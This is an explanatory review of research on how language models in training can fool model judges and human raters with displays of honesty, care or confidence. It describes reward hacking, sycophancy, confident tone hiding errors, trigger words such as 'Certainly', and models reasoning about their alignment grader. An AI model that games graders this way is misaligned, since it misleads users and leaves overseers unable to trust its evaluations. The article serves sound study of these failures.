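# Model judges and human raters: which is easier to fool with displays of good values?

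## How graders shape a model in training, and what performing a value means

Large language models are programs that produce text. Developers first train a model on a vast body of writing, then shape it further by rewarding some of its replies more than others. A *grader* evaluates each reply to determine its reward. Some graders are *human raters*, paid annotators or ordinary users who score or compare replies. Others are *model judges*, language models that developers have prompted or trained to score another model's output. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*.

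A policy can get the same reward by being honest, careful or correct, or by producing text that makes the grader think it is. The latter is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what the developers meant it to measure. It can happen with correctness, where a wrong program may look right, and with values such as honesty and caution, where there is often no answer key.

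### From a verdict to a reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first collect human judgments of outputs, typically by asking a rater to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. They then use these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number that is higher for the kind of reply people chose. Finally, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes new replies, the reward model scores them without a rater reading them first, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable.

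The last step usually includes a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a common form of the objective, which is to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π‖π_ref). Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and KL measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the policy can move far from the reference model to increase its reward.

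*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. In the first stage, which was supervised, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites.

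In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each provoking prompt. A separate feedback model compared them using one principle drawn at random from sixteen, one of which asked for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probability the feedback model gave to each reply as the label. They combined 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and fitted one reward model to the mixture. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

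So in that first system, the judge's verdicts reached the policy through a fitted model, as people's verdicts do. In some later systems, the judge scores each reply directly. Bai and colleagues pointed out that RLHF was already a step towards automated supervision, because the reward comes from a model rather than directly from a person.

### What developers want, what raters say, what the policy earns

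*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people conflate when they use the term "human feedback" loosely.

- The **intended reward** is what the developers want, for instance correct programs or true answers. Establishing it can take several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for training at scale.
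- The **human reward** is the verdict that developers can afford to collect, usually from one person working against the clock.
- The **training reward** is the automatic score that the algorithm pushes up. In RLHF it is usually the output of a reward model, and it inherits the weaknesses of the people whose choices went into it.

In one experiment, the researchers had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how their subjects checked code. The subjects wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and to 0 otherwise. This crude score correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 correlation between human raters. Actual correctness, measured by passing the full set of tests, correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. People accepted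 more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained on rewards of this kind.

RLAIF leaves the intended reward unchanged, but the training reward now comes from a model's interpretation of written principles. The human reward enters only later, when people test or use the finished system. A policy may therefore learn to satisfy the judge with text that no person would find convincing, or with text that convinces both the judge and people.

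### Performed values

Suppose a user with toothache has taken eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets and two sachets of a cold remedy since the morning, and asks whether two more tablets before bed would be all right. One reply explains that each sachet contains another gram of paracetamol, so the user has already taken six grams today, when the usual adult limit is four. It tells the user to take no more and to call a poisons line or a doctor now, even if they feel well. Another reply sympathises with the pain, stresses that safety comes first, warns that painkillers can be dangerous, and suggests reading the label and speaking to a pharmacist, but never adds up how much the user has taken.

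The sympathetic reply is a *performed value*, which is text that signals honesty, care or caution to a grader without the conduct that the value calls for. The reply offers sympathy in place of the sum, though nothing in it is false and sympathy would be welcome alongside the sum. The term doesn't imply intent, because if graders favour replies that sound concerned, training makes such replies more common whether or not anything in the policy represents the grader.

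A grader who sees only the text could easily prefer the sympathetic reply, because its merits are obvious and it makes no claim that could be wrong. To recognize the merits of the other reply, the grader must find out what the sachets contain, know the limit and redo the arithmetic. That reply is also blunt, and it would be dangerous if the arithmetic were wrong.

A written criterion does not ensure that a policy does what the criterion describes. If the grader's instructions include "the reply checks the dose", a policy might learn to write "I have checked your dose carefully" without checking it. Shan and Shao describe this pattern in training with a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one. They write that policies learn to repeat the keywords, for example "I have ensured safety", without doing the underlying work. This is their own synthesis of the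 literature, not a measured effect.

Bai and colleagues saw models perform a value under both kinds of grader. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had picked the more harmless of two replies, and the resulting assistants fell back on canned lines such as "I can't answer that". The researchers concluded that the workers had been rewarding evasiveness, which looks cautious and is easy to produce. The models they trained on AI feedback were almost never evasive. When training ran too long, however, those models responded harshly to harmful prompts and added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to those prompts. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

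This may not have been a fair comparison, because the workers were asked only to choose the less harmful reply and their instructions did not penalise evasion. The feedback model's principles also mattered. When the researchers reworded them to discourage over-reaction, the replies seemed to improve.

### What "failing worse" can mean

*Susceptibility* is how much an irrelevant cue changes a grader's verdict on a fixed output. To measure it without any training, an experimenter could add a line of sympathy to the blunt reply about paracetamol, change nothing else, and record the difference in score. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, acting as a judge, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

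*Exploitability* is how far a grader's verdicts differ from the truth after a policy has trained against them. Measuring it requires versions of the policy from before and after training, and an independent standard of correctness. Wen and colleagues compare the rise in human approval with the rise in correctness. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the policy has become more persuasive but no more correct. They also track the *false positive rate*, the share of bad outputs that a grader accepts as good. To make the comparison fair, they compute it only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

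Wen and colleagues argue that a policy which exploits only the training reward does less harm, because people can recognise the bad output and reject it. Their examples include a boat in a video game that went in circles hitting the same target, and a summariser that scored well on an automatic measure but produced barely readable text. A person would soon notice either failure, but one that also persuades human readers may go uncorrected.

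These measures may rank the graders differently. A model judge's score might shift only slightly when a certain phrase appears, but if it shifts by the same amount every time, training can exploit it heavily by putting the phrase into every reply. A human rater's score might shift a lot one day and not at all the next, which is poor judgement but gives training only a weak signal.

Human raters may be easier to fool because they have little time to check each answer. Wen and colleagues, following earlier work, gave people three minutes to check an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word-pieces) and ten minutes to check a program. Under that load, people take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Earlier research cited in the study found that people approved flawed replies that were assertive, flattering or long. A model judge can read the whole passage every time and does not get tired.

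A model judge is one fixed function that a large training run may query millions of times, so a quirk that no person shares can become a reliable source of reward. Even the 2022 research runs in *Constitutional AI* drew on a pool of nearly 1.3 million prompts. A crowd of human raters is harder to exploit in this way because their quirks differ, but that doesn't protect against a bias they all share.

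But the argument from repetition also applies to RLHF. The policy is trained against a reward model, which is also a fixed function, with the raters' common biases and some errors of its own. Most training experiments therefore compare people with models only indirectly. They compare a model of people's choices with another model's verdicts, then use people to test the results.

### Who grades values in practice

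Some evidence supported the use of model judges from the start. Bai and colleagues wrote or collected 438 pairs of replies that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Large language models that reasoned step by step picked the better reply almost as often as reward models fitted to several hundred thousand human labels. People still judged whether the method had worked. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants and found those trained on AI feedback more harmless. Anthropic later said that the model had received no human data on harmlessness.

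Anthropic has since replaced the sixteen principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, written mainly for the model to read. Anthropic warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not always match the description. When the company published a new version in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so human feedback is not the only guide.

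Anthropic still uses human feedback. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of alignment training at the time of Claude 4, in 2025, used standard chat-based RLHF data. The company has since added documents about Claude's constitution, example replies that reason through ethical questions, and a wider range of training environments. Its September 2026 system card still lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers.

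Anthropic's published tests of how its models behave rely heavily on model judges. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness in which another Claude model grades the answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. In the honesty test, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims of finished work. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the same family, scored transcripts on several dozen dimensions, although experts also read hundreds of transcripts.

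*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's grading arrangement for GPT-5. One automatic scorer rates how well a reply keeps to a written safety policy, another rates how helpful it is, and the two scores are multiplied. Both scorers use only the prompt and the final reply, as the grader does in the paracetamol case. The helpfulness score also gives credit for constructive alternatives and well-reasoned refusals, where being helpful differs little from appearing helpful. The evaluation used both human reviewers and automatic graders.

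xAI handed still softer qualities to models. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of that chatbot, the company used frontier reasoning models to evaluate replies and so to optimise style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. xAI calls them reward models, but by the usage here they are model judges. Users gave their verdict on live traffic, where they preferred the new version to the old in 64.78% of blind comparisons. That figure measures appeal, and a performed kindness can have plenty of it.

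Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in Chinese developers' technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-play data include expressiveness and coherence. Shan and Shao caution that companies often document these practices only in part, so any account of who grades what is incomplete.

Models sometimes write about their graders during training. Anthropic had a Claude model search the training transcripts of Mythos 5.1 for reasoning about a grader or reward that the prompt had not mentioned. Such reasoning appeared in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. In the environments that train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic does not think most flagged cases involve gaming, but it considers awareness of an alignment grader more concerning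 than other kinds because it may undermine oversight.

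## What theory predicts about exploiting each grader

### Why training finds a grader's errors

During reinforcement learning, a policy typically writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is reinforced as much as a right one. If the policy never produces a right answer, accepted wrong answers are its only source of reward, and training shifts it towards them.

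Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this process as natural selection among types of answer. They assume that the grader errs at random, accepting all right answers with one fixed probability (the true positive rate) and all wrong answers with another (the false positive rate). J is the first rate minus the second. The probability p of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

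dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Only J can change sign, so it decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise in the verdicts only slows this down. If J is zero, training makes no systematic progress, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers saw the same switch at zero when they trained a model on Python problems with artificial grading errors.

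Errors that follow a pattern behave differently. If a judge accepts any reply that contains a certain phrase, its false positive rate rises as the policy uses that phrase more often, so J can start high and fall to zero during training.

### The gap between approval and accuracy

Suppose a policy answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The grader wrongly rejects a share FNR of the right answers (the false negative rate), and its false positive rate is FPR. The share of all answers that pass is

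pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

and subtracting *a* from both sides gives

pass rate − a = (1 − a)FPR − a · FNR.

The gap between approval and accuracy is the wrong answers accepted minus the right answers rejected, each as a share of all answers. Since the false positive rate (FPR) cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most ten points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but by up to eighty points for one that is right 20% of the time. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) derives this ceiling for model judges and reports a gap close to it in a model trained on its own verdicts.

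The same arithmetic applies to human raters. A gap of zero doesn't show that a grader is accurate, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If half the answers are right and the grader misjudges a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, the pass rate is still 50% and the gap is zero.

For values, *a* is the share of replies that contain the conduct itself, which in the paracetamol case is adding up the dose. If a policy adds up the dose in one reply out of ten, its approval rate can exceed that share by up to ninety percentage points. But without an answer key for honesty or care, developers may not know how large this gap can get.

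### Two graders with the same error rate

A hypothetical policy answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and cannot learn the other 600, so it can gain reward only by changing which wrong answers it gives. Either of two graders can score its answers, and both accept every right answer and 20% of wrong ones.

One grader is a model judge that always accepts the same fifth of possible wrong answers, perhaps those laid out as a tidy calculation. The other is a large pool of people, and each answer goes to one of them at random. That person has a 20% chance of accepting any wrong answer, whatever it looks like.

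Before training, each grader accepts 120 of the 600 wrong answers. Training against the judge moves all 600 into the judge's weak fifth, where it accepts every one. The policy's pass rate with the judge rises from 52% to 100% while accuracy stays at 40%, so the gap between them reaches its maximum of 60 points. The people still accept about 120 of these answers. Training against the people would not have helped the policy, because they are equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

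If all the people like a confident tone, and it raises each person's chance of accepting a wrong answer to 50%, the policy can learn to use that tone. The people then accept 300 wrong answers. That is still fewer than the judge accepts, but the gap has shrunk from 480 answers to 300.

A majority vote of five people loses even more of its advantage:

| The policy's 600 wrong answers | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by one person | Accepted by a majority of five |
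|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 120 | 120 | 35 |
| All in the judge's weak fifth | 600 | 120 | 35 |
| All in the weak fifth, in a confident tone | 600 | 300 | 300 |

Majority voting reduces errors when each person is more likely to reject a wrong answer than accept it. It has no effect if each person accepts 50% of wrong answers, and it increases errors above that rate. If the tone of wrong answers raised each person's acceptance rate to 60%, a majority of five would accept 68% of them.

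The example assumes that the raters are independent in a very strict sense. Even if raters never influence one another, some mistakes are subtle enough to get past most of them. Training can move the policy towards any wrong answer that raters are, on average, more likely to accept.

### Evidence on random and patterned errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this example in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers, where they knew every right answer, and added errors to the grader. Random errors, including at a 20% false positive rate, delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

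False positives that followed a pattern did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any reply containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote something like Python code and made up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct grader. It also reports that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This supports the idea that inconsistent human biases are harder to exploit, at least when the policy can get more reward by answering correctly.

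The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how much its errors would harm training. In another test, the grader accepted answers close enough to the correct sum. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, keeping only those on one side of the correct sum. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the errors consistently pushed the policy in one direction.

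It is less clear how independent people's errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Across three datasets, human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

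That comparison favours people, but it cannot detect the errors that matter most here. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers of 100 people, and took the majority of those 100 as the truth, so a mistake that most of them made counts as correct. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can plausibly shift many raters' judgement in the same direction, which is one reason to expect shared mistakes, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

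Adding more model judges may not help much either, since Zhou proves that no ordinary voting rule removes errors that come from the judges' shared sense of what looks plausible.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

In RLHF, the policy is trained against a reward model fitted to raters' judgments, so it can exploit only the rater errors that the reward model has learned. The reward model is unlikely to learn one person's isolated lapse, but it still learns biases that many raters share. Using a reward model therefore protects mainly against errors that were already hard to exploit.

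Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the errors that the reward model adds. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and defined the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

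They described the true reward under reinforcement learning with the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. The constant α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the true reward fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

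Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two kinds of error. The first is unrelated to quality and normally distributed. With this kind, the true reward still rises, but by less than the reward model's score. If the errors and true quality vary equally, it rises half as much. The second kind occurs on replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, and it makes the true reward fall. For instance, longer answers might be better within the training data, and the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

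Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out human raters' mistakes, because the labels from the model that stood in for the raters were correct by definition. They acknowledge this and cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. People who check the finished system can make the same kind of mistake.

### Changing people and improving judges

A pool of raters changes over time, and people may notice a trick they have seen before, but this helps only if their new verdicts are used to train the policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true reward. Under their assumptions, a hundred rounds give twice the benefit of ten. Developers can also replace or retrain a model judge between rounds, so whether it stays fixed is partly their choice.

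Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty grader with a correct one. Using the correct grader once every ten steps was enough to rescue the runs that had stalled, but the collapsing run needed it every other step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By analogy, better grading might restore good conduct without removing the display of good values.

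A fixed grader also does not always become less reliable during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on code tests that pass some faulty programs. The tests still separated good programs from bad on average, and false positives did not increase during training. A policy can exploit a weakness only if it finds it and can reproduce it.

One argument for model judges is that developers can improve them. Human raters can get more time or better tools, but their ability to check an answer unaided changes little. But a judge must also keep up with the policy it grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. This result did not come from reinforcement learning, and human raters may also miss more errors as the errors become subtler.

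*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that more labels help only slowly. The achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL distance. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, fit this closely, although a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well. The result weakens one argument for RLAIF, since even a vast supply of cheap labels brings only a modest improvement. It also assumes that labels are correct or randomly noisy, so it doesn't show how to remove a bias that the labeller repeats.

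### Reward hacking as lost information

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a general account called the *proxy compression hypothesis*. What people want from a reply depends on many things, including truth, tone and safety, but a grader reduces them to one score. Replies that differ in ways people care about can therefore get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. The policy and the grader may also adapt to each other over repeated training in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

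On this account, RLHF compresses many people's varied judgements into one number, and a policy can exploit traits that reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone. RLAIF compresses one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. The hypothesis explains why both can fail but gives no reason to expect one to fail worse than the other. Lost information also doesn't always lead to exploitation, as the leaky code tests show.

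*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) helps show which weaknesses a policy exploits. The researchers planted biases in a model judge, such as biases towards certain words or self-praise. In two of eight settings, the policy never exploited the bias. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, generally sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good replies. Expressions of care and caution may often be such features.

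### Predictions that experiments can check

- Training should widen the gap between approval and accuracy most where the policy is often wrong and cannot easily improve. The ceiling itself is arithmetic, so the useful test is how close each grader comes to it.
- If human errors are mostly independent, training on human approval should barely raise people's false positive rate. A large rise would point to shared biases that the policy can learn.
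- If a judge's weaknesses are its own, a policy trained against it should fool that judge far more than it fools other judges or people. Errors that also fool the others would show that the graders share a blind spot.
- A grader's susceptibility to a cue should predict its exploitability poorly unless experimenters also measure how often the policy already produces the cue and whether it accompanies good work.
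- Displays that usually accompany good conduct, such as sympathy or a safety warning, should spread earlier in training than arbitrary tricks, under either kind of grader.

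## Tests that change the wording but not the substance

The hard part of measuring susceptibility is changing only how a reply sounds or how it is labeled. A model told to sound more confident may also make different claims, and a label may contain information that a sensible grader should use.

### Confident text hides errors from people

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what human raters notice and miss. The models that wrote the texts being rated are long out of date, but the study was about the raters.

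The researchers began with ten errors that a reply can contain. It can be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic or badly formatted. It can refuse a reasonable request, or go beyond what a chatbot can do, for instance by offering to make a phone call. It can state something false, misrepresent the request or contradict itself. One group of crowdworkers marked which of these errors appeared in each of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

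The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less, although they are arguably worse. Four of the ten errors, including harmfulness, had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, too few to show how raters treat them.

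Raters' general impression of a reply also influenced how they rated its specific qualities. As an attention test, the researchers sometimes showed a reply that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these replies as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Raters saw only the 1,500 resulting texts.

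These instructions could change the actual number of errors in a text, so the researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. The table compares their factual checks with the crowdworkers' and excludes refusals.

| Version of the text | Crowdworkers found a factual error | The researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
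| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three versions in exactly the wrong order. By the researchers' count, the assertive texts had errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found errors in them less than a third as often. The crowdworkers showed the same pattern when checking whether a text misrepresented the request. They found this error in 2.6% of the assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 19.3%.

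The researchers' own figures are rough. They made 300 checks across five versions, about 60 each, so the 12.5% and 24.6% represent perhaps seven and fifteen faulty texts. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. But crowdworkers found errors in assertive text at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

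Lack of time probably contributed. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid 60p for checking two texts. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair. A confident tone may therefore have worked mainly by persuading people that they didn't need to look anything up.

Complex language, another sign of competence, did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors at about the same rate in the simple and complex versions, although the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

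### Why the correlation with quality does not settle the cause

A third group of raters scored how assertive each text was. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with other raters' scores for overall quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, so the correlation doesn't show that people reward confidence for its own sake. Assertive replies may really be better, or raters may describe a good reply as assertive because it is good.

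The correlation has other possible explanations. The raters' form asked how "assertive and persuasive" a reply was, and readers think well of a persuasive reply almost by definition. A more capable model might also write replies that are both better and more confident. Refusals may have added to the correlation, because the cautious instruction raised their share from 3.5% to 24% and raters disliked them more than any other error.

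The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause, because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive texts received slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, and cautious texts received the lowest. But the cautious texts were also often shorter and made fewer claims, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate tone. The evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice is therefore stronger than the evidence that people give higher scores for the tone itself.

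When the instructions required human raters to check for the listed errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely. A written checklist can thus help human raters as well as model judges.

### Agreeable answers and a model's reputation

A reply can also please a rater by agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. The reward models may have learned this preference from people.

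People's verdict on a reply can also depend on who they believe wrote it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models. For two-thirds of them, the page introducing the model described a stronger or weaker one than they were about to use. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Each person then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

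Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they completed three tasks, but it did not close. The quality of their work depended on which model they had actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

The researchers then examined what predicted the change in each person's ratings. A rise of one standard deviation in how well the model met expectations was associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation in the ratings. Growing confidence in working with the model had a similar association. The quality of the work had almost no association with the ratings. Its standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither was significant.

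This last result is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, although the human raters agreed with one another no better. Noisy quality scores tend to make a strong relationship look weak. People also rated a model after a whole session, whereas raters in RLHF usually compare single replies. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from raters, which would remove the stated reputation but not a style that people recognise.

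### How judges treat confidence, hedging and flattery

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven model judges and seven reward models on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers twelve kinds of bias. The researchers started with pairs of replies in which people had chosen the better one. A language model then rewrote both replies, giving the worse one more of the feature under test and the better one less. In the test of assertiveness, it made the worse reply more confident and removed the confident phrasing from the better one.

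Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the rewritten replies. The researchers kept a pair only if that model still agreed with the original human choice, which left 351 pairs for assertiveness and 295 for sycophancy. They measured susceptibility with the formula

bias sensitivity = (right verdicts that become wrong after rewriting) / (all verdicts that were right before rewriting)

Confident wording overturned between 5.9% and 68.4% of the graders' correct verdicts, and sycophancy overturned between 8.1% and 50.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest figure for both. Prometheus 7B and Auto-J 13B, two small models trained specifically to judge, had the highest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general model, confident wording overturned 35.3% of correct verdicts and sycophancy overturned 39.7%. The reward models ranged from 6.3% to 28.1% for confident wording and from 10.5% to 20.5% for sycophancy.

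The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the choice between a judge and a reward model. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to that choice. Two of the reward models were right about 83% of the time before any rewriting, but across all the biases that applied to them, one lost 11.4% of its right verdicts and the other lost 23.3%. Longer replies overturned 11.2% to 73.8% of right verdicts, and attractive formatting overturned 12.2% to 61.9%.

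The formula counts every right verdict that becomes wrong, including some that would have changed after any rewriting. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 verdicts, or about two percentage points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 the other way, a net loss of more than 21 points. A sensitivity of 6% or 8% may therefore be largely noise for the strongest judges.

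The filtering could also make strong judges look better than they are. The researchers dropped any pair whose display fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benchmark contains few of the displays most likely to fool similar models. It covers only judges from 2025 or earlier.

The assertiveness test is also relevant to honesty, because the better reply often sounded less sure than the worse one. A judge that dislikes hedging penalises a model for admitting uncertainty. But Zhou and colleagues changed both replies at once, so their test can't distinguish a penalty for hedging from a reward for confidence. They also didn't test whether a judge rewards a show of humility, such as a warning that the answer might be wrong, when the answer is no more reliable.

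The results for people are similar. Crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious text than in assertive text, even though the cautious text contained fewer. The two studies use different texts and measures, so they can't show which kind of grader favours confidence more. They do suggest that both kinds can rate a model lower for honestly expressing doubt.

### A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer acceptable

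Model answers often come with explanations, and a grader can reasonably give some weight to a good one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested what happens when the explanation supports a wrong answer. They gave 14 model judges images, including medical scans and charts, with questions about them and proposed answers, but no answer key. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

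Judges saw the same answers alone, with a plain explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or with an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, 29.7% of those with a plain explanation, 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning, and 29.9% of those with a persuasive argument. Deliberate persuasion was therefore no more effective than an ordinary explanation.

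The choice of persuasion technique mattered little. Threats lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and a technique that packed in information lowered it by 14.4. Across the techniques, the amount of persuasive language did not correlate with the size of the drop. Rules against emotional or manipulative language would therefore not have protected these judges.

The content of the explanation did matter. Judges were slightly less willing to accept an answer when its explanation was generic text about "carefully examining the image" that gave no reason for that particular answer. They were much less willing when the explanation came from another question. A display of care was therefore not enough to persuade these judges without an explanation that supported the specific answer.

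Explanations made judges more willing to accept right answers too. The average share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with a plain explanation. To separate willingness to accept from ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, and R is the share of right answers rejected. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Explanations made the judges more lenient, lowering c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, but did not clearly change how well they told right from wrong (d′).

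Their overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, which hides the rise in false positives. Suppose a policy is right 40% of the time and a judge makes errors at the average rates in this study. Without explanations, the judge's approval rate exceeds the policy's accuracy by about 25 points (0.6 × 0.576 for false positives, minus 0.4 × 0.233 for false negatives). With plain explanations, the gap is about 37 points. An evaluator who looked only at the approval rate would think the policy had improved.

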